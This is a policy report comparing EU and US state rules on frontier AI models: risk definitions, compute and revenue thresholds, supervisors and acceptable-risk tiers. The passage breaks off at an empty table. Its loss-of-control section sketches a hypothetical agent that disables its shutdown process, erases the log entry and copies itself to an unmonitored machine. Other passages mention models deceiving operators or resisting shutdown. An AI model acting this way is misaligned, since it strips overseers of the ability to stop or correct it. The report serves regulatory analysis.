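# How AI regulators turn catastrophic-risk categories into monitoring duties

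## The risks, the laws and the supervisors

The European Union and three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have adopted laws on the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they increasingly work as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little human involvement. Each law lists a few very large dangers and requires the developers of frontier models (general-purpose models trained with enough computing power to fall under the strictest duties) to assess them, watch for them and report to a public body.

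Risk categories such as "loss of control" are too broad to measure directly. Before a developer can monitor such a risk, someone has to decide what to observe, what level is too high, and who must be told. Legislatures have made some of these decisions but have left most of the technical ones to developers and to supervisors, the public bodies that receive the reports or enforce the duties.

### Loss of control and attacks on critical infrastructure

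Loss of control occurs when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, a company might use an agent to run its own computing cluster and instruct it to keep a long job going. The agent could then disable the process that would have shut the job down, remove the change from the logs, and start a second copy of itself on a machine that nobody monitors. The people responsible would have lost the means to overrule the agent, even though no one outside the company had attacked anything and the agent might be pursuing exactly the goal it received.

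AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure target systems that a society cannot go without for long, such as electricity, water, hospitals and payments. A model might help a human attacker find a flaw in an electrical substation's software and write the code to exploit it, or it might run the whole attack as an agent. The EU includes such attacks in the wider category of cyber offence. The US state laws use narrower wording that covers cyberattacks a model conducts without meaningful human oversight. An infrastructure attack can also involve loss of control, as when an agent attacks a power grid against its operator's wishes.

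The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, harmful manipulation (using a model to distort what people believe or do) and threats to fundamental rights. The states share the concern with weapons but do not list manipulation. The California legislature's findings, which open AGORA's database copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), give hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples of risks.

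### From a category to an action

Older hazards, such as the steel tank of compressed air in a car workshop, show what a full set of answers looks like. The risk category is explosion, which an inspector can't check directly, so an engineer breaks it down into risk scenarios. In one, water collects at the bottom of the tank and rust thins the wall until the steel gives way at ordinary pressure. In another, the switch that stops the compressor fails and the pressure climbs. The indicator for the first scenario is wall thickness, which an inspector can measure with an ultrasonic gauge. The indicator for the second is pressure, which an inspector can read on the tank's dial.

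The acceptable levels for the two indicators are a minimum wall thickness in millimetres and a maximum pressure, which is stamped on a plate on the tank. Engineers know from bursting steel roughly where it fails, and they set the limits well short of that point. The owner has the monitoring duty and must keep the safety valve working and bring in an inspector at fixed intervals. The inspector writes a report, and if the wall is too thin, the authority can order the tank out of service.

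The process runs from risk category to scenario, indicator, acceptable level, monitoring duty, report and finally the supervisor's action. Each step depends on the one before it. For example, if no acceptable level has been set, a developer can measure an indicator but has no basis for deciding when to stop.

The EU has tried to build most of this chain for AI in its Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out one way to meet the legal duties. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the steps. A developer must always assess four specified risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It writes scenarios for how each could happen, then tests the model. Tests can include benchmarks, red teaming (people deliberately trying to make the model do harm) and uplift studies, which measure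 how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model's help. The developer uses the results to estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and compares the estimate with risk tiers it set in advance. It may release the model only if every systemic risk (the EU's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models) is acceptable. It then monitors the model and reports incidents.

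For attacks on infrastructure, such a chain might start with a scenario in which a criminal group with modest skills uses a model to break into a water utility's control system. The indicator is the share of attempts in which the model gets through a simulated network of the same type. The developer monitors customer accounts for people trying the same thing, tells the supervisor if a real utility goes down, and restricts the model if the supervisor orders it to. But if the model gets through the simulated network in 30% of attempts, there is no table for converting that figure into the probability that a town loses its water, so no regulator can set a fixed limit. As CSET notes, the Code leaves developers to determine the acceptable level themselves. They must set it beforehand, which stops them from changing it as a release date approaches but doesn't ensure that the level was a good one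 to begin with.

The state laws fix the risk categories and the kinds of incident that a developer must report, but they leave even more of what comes between to the developer. Large developers must also publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how they manage catastrophic risk. It must cover the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer", in the words of the California text that AGORA reproduces. All three states penalise a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, so a developer that promises little has fewer commitments to breach.

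### Capability, propensity and affordance

The danger from an AI model depends on three separate properties, and the EU Code treats all three as things to assess.

Capability is what a model can do, such as finding an unknown flaw in a piece of industrial software. Propensity is what it tends to do when it has the choice. CSET's example is a tendency to hallucinate, or state invented things as fact. For loss of control, the relevant tendencies would include deceiving its operators or resisting a shutdown. Affordance is what the model's surroundings let it do. Affordances include internet access, a company's passwords, permission to run code and the degree of human oversight.

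A scenario usually needs all three. A model that could disable its own monitoring but almost never tries is less worrying than one that tries often, and even a model that tries often can do little from inside a sealed test machine. The relative importance of these factors differs between the two risks. In an attack on a power grid, the human attacker can supply the intent, so capability matters most, and propensity matters mainly as the model's readiness to refuse. Propensity is central to loss of control, and it is harder to test than capability because a tendency may appear in one situation and not in another.

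Capabilities, propensities and affordances also change at different times. Training changes capabilities, but a customer can change affordances in an afternoon by connecting the model to a new tool, long after the developer has finished testing and without the developer changing the model. This is a good reason for post-market monitoring, which means gathering evidence after release. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), this monitoring has to cover capabilities, propensities and affordances, as well as the model's actual effects. The state laws have no such scheme. They tie the developer's thresholds to capabilities and address propensities mainly by requiring developers to report certain incidents, including a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

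### The laws and the Code

| Law | Adoption | Start of duties | Body that receives reports | Body that seeks or imposes penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (rules for general-purpose models) | 2024 | 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | AI Office of the European Commission | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General |
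| New York RAISE Act | December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General |
| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | Attorney General |

The EU AI Act is a general law on artificial intelligence that includes rules for frontier models. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. For a year, these duties applied to new models, but the Commission had no power to enforce them. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

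The Act is vague on how to do any of this, which is why the Code exists. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter covers systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still prove in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to prove compliance. CSET describes the benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity", while the Commission claims less, describing it as a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Christoph (2026) points out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that companies outside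 the Code can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. That count somewhat overstates the reach of the safety chapter, which concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta refused to sign any of the Code, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

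The state laws are very similar because New York and Illinois adopted most of California's text. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Amendments in March 2026 addressed her objection by aligning the act with California's law. This made the duties more uniform, but California's text does not quantify a dangerous capability either.

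Illinois added a new requirement, a yearly audit by an independent third party. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the three states have together created essentially a national framework, because their laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use. OpenAI, which endorsed the Illinois bill, has described the laws in similar terms. As of early December 2026, only California's law is in force, so this framework is still mostly a prospect.

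### Who supervises

The AI Office is the closest thing to a specialised regulator of frontier models. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises it.

California and Illinois chose emergency-management agencies, which ordinarily deal with earthquakes, fires and floods, to receive the reports. That choice makes sense if an AI incident is treated as a disaster that needs a fast response, but less sense if the task is to judge whether a developer's cyber benchmark measures the right thing. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* instead creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. In all three states the attorney general, the state's chief lawyer,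 goes to court to seek the main penalties. An attorney general acts after a breach and does not normally run a monitoring programme.

These differences affect who could supply the missing criteria. New York's new office can write rules, a power that *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists among the act's main features. The office could in principle specify more precisely what a framework must measure. California's Office of Emergency Services may issue regulations that recognise equivalent federal reporting rules, but SB 53 gives it no general power to define a catastrophic risk more closely. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers, but its remit does not extend to what makes a model dangerous. In Illinois, the agency can recommend legislative changes under the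 Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, examine frontier models and develop ways of testing them. Neither institute has regulatory powers. Companies voluntarily give them access to models before release, as Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to do with CAISI in May 2026, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). Developers can legally ignore the institutes' findings, but those findings can still reach a regulator. When signatories of the EU Code draw up their list of risks, they must consider guidance from the international network of such institutes if the AI Office has endorsed it for this purpose.

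### Federal action in the United States

The federal government has so far created voluntary arrangements and some uncertainty about the state laws. In December 2025 the White House directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard that would purport to override state rules. The law firm Crowell & Moring doubts that such a standard would survive a legal challenge without a clear mandate from Congress.

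The next step, Executive Order 14409, addressed cyberattacks directly. President Donald Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* explains that the order sets up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The results determine which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers may then give the government access to them 30 days before release. Mitchell (2026) stresses in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that the order contains no mandatory licensing or pre-clearance. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House presented it as a way to secure critical infrastructure. The administration has since finalised the framework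 for these previews, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. A federal indicator for cyberattack risk may well exist, but a state supervisor cannot build a public duty on a classified benchmark. A measure of cyber capability also reveals little about the other risk, a model's tendency to escape control.

In September 2026, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, in a draft that would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). But two weeks later, the White House issued an order on "super intelligence" together with an industry accord, and the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and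 industry accord*).

By early December Congress had passed no law displacing the state duties, but the state laws partly allow for one. In California and New York, the supervisor may recognise a federal incident-reporting standard that is roughly equivalent to the state's or stricter, and developers can then follow the federal standard instead. Illinois's agency must designate such standards, but only if they also require independent audits.

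## Defining the risk and deciding which developers are covered

Every duty in these laws depends on how they define the relevant harm and the models and companies they cover. The EU defines the harm broadly, without figures. The states put figures on the size of the harm but recognise only a short list of ways a model can cause it.

### Systemic risk and catastrophic risk

Article 3(65) of the AI Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. First, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Second, it must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Third, it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which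 includes the companies that build products on the model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, reprints this definition in an appendix to its Safety and Security chapter.

None of this specifies how large an impact must be to count as significant. A blackout in one city might qualify, or the blackout might have to span several countries. Under a literal reading of the first condition, a risk can also stop qualifying as the technology advances. Suppose only the best models can break into a water utility today, but most models can in two years. The capability would no longer set the best models apart, so the risk would arguably no longer be specific to them, even though the utility would be in more danger.

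The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property worth more than $1 billion is damaged or lost. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

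- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois use virtually the same definition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

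The two figures provide a measurable criterion, which the EU text lacks, but only for harm that has already happened. Before release, a developer needs to know how likely the harm must be for the risk to count as "material", and the statute gives no probability. One developer could treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of a deadly blackout as material while another ignored it.

The single-incident rule may also exclude a series of smaller attacks. If a model attacked 40 utilities over a year and did $50 million of damage at each, the total would be $2 billion, but a lawyer could argue that these were 40 separate incidents, each far below the threshold. It is unclear how much of a blackout's cost would count. Much of it may be lost business, and the definition does not settle whether that is a loss of property. The definition covers tangible and intangible property but excludes a fall in the value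 of shares.

The state definition also has three exclusions. The first covers lawful activity of the federal government, and the second covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. The third, which affects testing most, covers risks from information that anyone can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). This excludes risks from information found in a textbook, but not from information available only through a competitor's chatbot.

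This exclusion fits the advice of the working group appointed by California's governor, which wanted legislators to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what search engines and other older tools already make possible. The exclusion is hard to apply when each fact is public and the model assembles them. For example, a model might draw on a public list of flaws in pump controllers to produce a working plan, not available online, for using six of them in the right order.

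### Loss of control, cyberattacks and infrastructure

The Code's entry on loss of control covers the risk that people lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This risk may emerge from sources including misalignment with human intent or values, self-replication, deception, "resistance to goal modification" and power-seeking behaviour. On loss of control, the states' definition of catastrophic risk refers only to a model evading the control of its developer or user. SB 53 also requires developers to report loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, but it does not define "loss of control".

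The EU wording covers people losing the ability to control a model, while the state wording covers a model evading control. If a company let an agent run so many of its systems that nobody could switch it off without halting the business, people would have lost the ability to shut it down reliably, but it would be odd to call this evasion. Evasion also counts towards a catastrophic risk only if the harm threshold is met. An agent that copied itself to an outside server and did $10 million of damage would have evaded control without causing a catastrophe in the legal sense. The Code sets no minimum level of harm. Its list of possible sources of lost control gives developers at least some idea of what to test for, and researchers have proposed their own definitions for such tests.

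Neither text specifies how much control is enough. The Code's "reliably" and the states' "evading" come without an error rate, so it is unclear whether a model that ignores one instruction in 10,000 is under enough control.

The Code's entry on cyber offence covers models that help to bring about "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", such as attacks on critical infrastructure. A model can help by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing the impact they can achieve, for example by automating the search for vulnerabilities. Infrastructure also appears in two of the Code's supporting lists. Developers must draw on the first list when they look for further systemic risks, and its examples include risks to critical sectors or infrastructure. The second list covers affordances that can create risk, such as a model's access to physical systems, including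 critical infrastructure.

California's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention critical infrastructure. It covers attacks on power grids and water systems only as "cyberattacks," a term the statute does not define, and only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. This creates an odd difference between weapons and cyberattacks. When a model gives expert help to someone building a biological weapon, the resulting risk can be catastrophic under the statute. But the cyberattack clause does not apply, regardless of the death toll, when a model gives equally expert help to hackers who direct an attack on a power grid themselves.

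The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, described the danger more broadly. In a hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), he warned of models that would make it easier for someone to take down the banks or the power grid. The text before the committee covered that kind of assistance for weapons but not for cyberattacks.

Many real attacks would fall in between. A hacker might choose the target, start an agent and check on it once a day. The statute does not define meaningful oversight, so a developer cannot tell whether this scenario belongs in its risk assessment.

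| Element | EU AI Act and Code | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Significant impact on the EU market, with no figure | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
| Loss of control | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | The model evades its developer's or user's control |
| Cyberattacks | Includes help to human attackers | Only attacks without meaningful human oversight |
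| Critical infrastructure | Named as an example of a target | Covered only through "cyberattack" |
| Training compute | Over 10^25 operations (presumption) | Over 10^26 operations |
| Revenue | No trigger | Over $500 million for the heavier duties |

### How California narrowed its definition

The state wording resulted from two years of bargaining. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He then appointed the working group, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53.

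In July 2025 the new bill still covered human-led attacks. The version in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) tied catastrophic risk to a "dangerous capability", such as the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". It also counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would probably have treated the 40 attacks on utilities as one case. The committee's amendments that month widened the definition in one respect, by lowering the number of casualties required from 100 to 50.

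By 5 September, amendments had removed the references to assistance with cyberattacks and to schemes and courses of conduct. They had also added the three exclusions and, for the listed crimes, replaced "limited human intervention" with no meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision. In its second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection presented the changes as a response to the bill's opponents. The same round of amendments dropped independent audits and the attorney general's power to update, by regulation, which developers the law covers.

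The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, called the definition "vague and overreaching" in a letter that the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) quotes at length. The association objected in particular to including evasion of human control, arguing that without clear technical criteria, a company might be investigated for what its model could do rather than what it had done. It also misdescribed the coverage test, criticizing a $100 million threshold based on the cost of compute when the bill used a revenue test.

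The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it further. They wanted more protection for trade secrets, and they wanted the bill to state clearly that developers are not responsible for models that unrelated companies have substantially modified. Anthropic supported the bill and welcomed that it relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The bill's sponsors, Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, accepted the narrower text. Adam Billen of Encode told the September hearing that the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders.

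The committee's list does not link each change to a group, so it is unclear who wanted help with cyberattacks removed. The Chamber of Progress's complaint about control had little visible effect, because the clause on evading a developer's or user's control kept almost the same wording from July to the final law and still lacked technical criteria. The California Senate approved the final version by 29 votes to 8, according to its *Senate Daily Summary* (2025).

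### Extreme risks and fundamental rights

In the EU, the main dispute over the definition is about which risks a developer must always assess. The AI Act names fundamental rights alongside public safety, and the Code includes risks to fundamental rights as one of its five types. But of the four risks that every signatory must assess, only harmful manipulation is defined with any mention of fundamental rights. For other possible harms, including discrimination and loss of privacy, the developer compiles its own list, analyses it and decides which risks are systemic.

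This difference in procedure is the best evidence that the Code favours extreme risks. A developer must write scenarios for loss of control even if it considers the danger remote, but if it concludes that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk, the Code requires no scenario or monitoring for discrimination. Companies have an obvious reason to keep their list of systemic risks short. Difficulty of measurement cannot justify favouring extreme risks, since some rights harms are easier to measure than loss of control. For example, a tester can give a model thousands of pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. A biased model with millions of users may also be doing harm now, while the worst loss-of-control scenarios have not happened.

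The main argument for the Code's approach is that Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as "specific" to high-impact capabilities. Small and old models also produce biased text, so bias is not specific to the most advanced ones. Samwald and colleagues treat this link to high-impact capabilities as essential, and treat growth with a model's reach as only a "contributing" characteristic. Defenders can add that other EU laws already protect privacy and regulate AI in hiring, while it is hard to name another EU law that would require developers to test whether their models resist shutdown.

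The argument from other laws has become weaker. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments in force since July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for many high-risk systems, the category that includes hiring tools, from August 2026 to December 2027. The argument from the word "specific" is stronger, but it applies only to harms that weaker models can also cause. A model that could work out the political views of millions of people from scattered posts would threaten rights because it was so capable. The Code recognises capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" as a source of systemic risk, but it lets the developer decide whether to list that risk.

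### Which models the laws cover

Both the EU and the states select models mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk. The state threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26.

A common rule of thumb estimates a language model's training compute as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of training tokens (word fragments). By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds. Doubling both quantities gives 2.4 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold but still below the states' threshold.

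Compute is a practical criterion for coverage because models trained with more of it can generally do more. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) point out that compute combines model size and the amount of data into one number that a developer can estimate fairly easily. The developer can do this before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. Requiring every AI company to prove that its model is not dangerous would cost far more than estimating compute.

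The same guidelines call compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". They are describing a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, which the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models of any kind, but the weakness applies at 10^25 too. Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually starts to miss dangerous models. Training compute also excludes the computing power a model uses while answering, which can improve its performance, and it gives no information about propensity or affordance.

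The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests can take a tiny fraction of that, so a company could do it and normally not take on those duties. SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training, fine-tuning and other material modifications towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, but the industry groups still thought it was unclear how the law treats outsiders who modify a developer's model.

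The threshold can also cover too many models. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. Many of these would be well behind the best models and so would lack the high-impact capabilities in the Act's definition. The drafters suggested raising the threshold, adding measures of capability and giving developers a fast way to contest the presumption. After the Commission's proposed amendments of November 2025 left the threshold unchanged, the industry group CCIA made a similar complaint, telling Euronews (2025) that it was "outdated".

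The EU has ways to correct such errors. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it, and can argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the systemic-risk duties end. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. Its criteria for doing so include benchmark results and the number of business users.

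SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and changing it requires a new law. This gives developers certainty, but it means California can't respond quickly to a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. California's working group thought that compute thresholds, if legislators used them at all, might work best as an "initial filter" to find companies that deserve a closer look. The EU procedure is closer to that advice, provided that the AI Office has enough staff to examine the companies it finds.

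### Revenue and the heavier state duties

The states add a second test, based on revenue. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. In California, only large developers must publish a frontier AI framework, summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model, and send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state. Smaller frontier developers must still report critical safety incidents and publish a short report on each new model, but that report covers matters such as supported languages and intended uses and need not contain a risk assessment.

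Revenue is an even less direct measure of danger than compute. A start-up could raise $2 billion from investors, train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have almost no sales. It would have no duty to publish how it manages catastrophic risk, even though its model would be among the most powerful in the world. The working group had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, citing DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with an influential model. The three business groups used the same example to argue that SB 53 should focus on model risk instead of developer size. CCIA complained that the California law left out some dangerous models, although in Europe it complained that the law covered too many.

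Wiener defended the test as a compromise, since start-ups lack the resources of Google, Meta or OpenAI. The compromise may leave only a small gap in coverage at present, because few small companies can afford to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The gap will grow as chips become cheaper.

### China and South Korea

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* describes loss of control in more dramatic terms than the Western laws. Its first version, from September 2024, says that AI could acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take power from people. The second version, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. The framework is guidance and creates no legal duties of its own. It addresses developers, service providers and users of AI in general, with no compute or revenue threshold.

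South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is binding but does not name loss of control as a separate risk. Developers of AI systems above a compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the US states. The act covers infrastructure separately, through duties on "high-impact" AI in areas such as energy and drinking water. Those duties depend on where an organisation uses the system, so they can apply to a small model below the compute threshold.

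## Setting the level of risk that is acceptable

Once a developer knows which harms the law covers, it has to decide how much risk of those harms it can accept. The AI Act sets no maximum level of acceptable risk, and under the Code, each developer sets its own and justifies it to the AI Office.

### The Code's procedure

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it will decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The Code (Samwald et al.) requires it to finalize the framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The Code does not require the Office's approval for release.

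The developer then identifies the model's risks under Measure 2.1, which are the four mandatory ones and any others it judges to be systemic. Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate" scenarios for each risk and leaves their number and detail to the developer. For cyber offence, one company might write a single scenario about an attack on infrastructure. Another might write separate scenarios for a criminal gang breaking into a water utility and for an AI agent attacking a power grid on its own. The second company would probably find more to test.

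Measure 3.3 requires the developer to model each risk by working out how a scenario could unfold and what the AI model changes. It calls for state-of-the-art methods but doesn't name one. A simple method is to multiply the probabilities of the steps in a scenario. Suppose a gang has to get into the utility's office network, move from there to the control system, write commands that the pumps accept, and avoid discovery until the water stops. If the chances of success at these steps, given success so far, are 50%, 10%, 20% and 50%, the attack succeeds 0.5% of the time. If an AI model raises the chance at the second step to 40% and at the third to 50%, the attack succeeds 5% of the time. With 20 attempts a year, the expected number of successful attacks rises from one every ten years to one a year.

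These figures are invented. A real developer could test its model on a simulated control system, but it would still have to guess some figures, such as how many gangs will attempt an attack.

Measure 3.4 requires the developer to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The developer may use numbers, such as a percentage range combined with a range of damage in euros, or words alone. The Code's examples include a score of "moderate" and a combination of "unlikely" probability and "high" impact. From the same evidence, one company could therefore report that it expects one successful attack a year, while another reports a moderate risk. A supervisor can compare the number with other companies' figures and with later events, but "moderate" is hard to compare with either. Words may be more honest when the figures are based on guesses, though a developer could also give a wide range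 and explain the guesses.

To set the acceptable level of risk, Measure 4.1 requires the developer to define risk tiers for each of the four mandatory risks. The developer must base the tiers on capabilities and may also use propensities or risk estimates. The tiers must be "measurable" and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has already reached, and describe the safeguards that each tier would require.

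A tier usually describes what a model can do, but acceptability concerns harm to people, so the developer has to explain how its tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable. This is partly circular, because the developer itself writes the criteria for acceptable risk. As a check, the developer sends the AI Office a written justification in a report on each model. The justification must include the conditions under which its argument would no longer hold.

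The developer must also apply a safety margin, but the Code doesn't specify how large it should be. Suppose a company sets a tier at solving half of one type of hacking challenge, and its model solves 8 of 20. The score is below the tier, but a model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would solve 8 or fewer about a quarter of the time. To keep the chance of missing such a model below 5%, the company would have to treat its model as having reached the tier if it solved 6 or more.

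This margin covers only luck. The Code also requires developers to allow for testers who fail to bring out a model's full ability, capabilities that improve after the test, and users who get around the safeguards. These allowances are much harder to calculate. Anthropic's original safety policy called for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its log of changes to the policy that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer. It could not predict the buffer with confidence using its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough predictions.

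Under Measure 4.2, the developer may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If it has not, or if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must take steps such as withholding the model, restricting access or adding safeguards, and then assess the risks again. Reaching a tier does not in itself prohibit release, since a developer can argue that its safeguards make the risks of a very capable model acceptable.

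### Why the Code has no performance indicators

Earlier drafts came closer to setting common measurements. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included examples of key performance indicators meant to show how well a developer was carrying out the Code's measures. In March 2025, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025) removed these indicators from the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and told stakeholders not to expect any in the final version.

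The drafting plan gives no direct reason, noting only that the drafters had "instead sharpened the reporting Commitments". Its general principles suggest two possible reasons. First, the drafters wanted measures that developers could not easily circumvent, and they listed "avoiding unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics" as one way to achieve this. Second, they wanted a Code that could keep up with the technology. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) similarly describes the third draft as giving developers flexibility in how they achieve its safety aims. The law firm Slaughter and May noted in *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* that the drafters had kept some of the indicators by moving them into the main text.

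The concern about circumvention is reasonable. If a supervisor counted hours of red teaming, a developer could add hours without finding more flaws. But indicators can also measure results, such as the share of harmful requests that get past a model's safeguards. A common definition of that share would have let the AI Office compare companies. Without one, the office receives detailed reports in which each company uses its own scale.

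### Thresholds under the state laws

The state laws require large developers to publish their thresholds but do not set any. California's law also has no equivalent of Measure 4.2, so a developer does not have to conclude that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model. The vetoed SB 1047 would have gone further by banning the release of unreasonably risky models. Under current law, the attorney general can ask whether a company followed its framework but has no legal standard for deciding whether the framework allows too much risk.

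A company's best-known safety policy may not be the document that matters in law. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense, not a statutory one, and the company addresses the thresholds in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks.

### Developers' own thresholds

Developers were writing such policies before any law required them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and the research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describes these documents as a foundation for the EU Act and for the laws of California and New York. Anthropic's current version, in force since July 2026, shows how a leading company decides what the laws leave open. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, is a template for a hypothetical developer that follows the Code. It binds no company,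 and METR cautions that the safeguards it lists may be insufficient, but it includes numbers for some of its tiers.

| Framework and risk | Threshold | What would count as crossing it |
|---|---|---|
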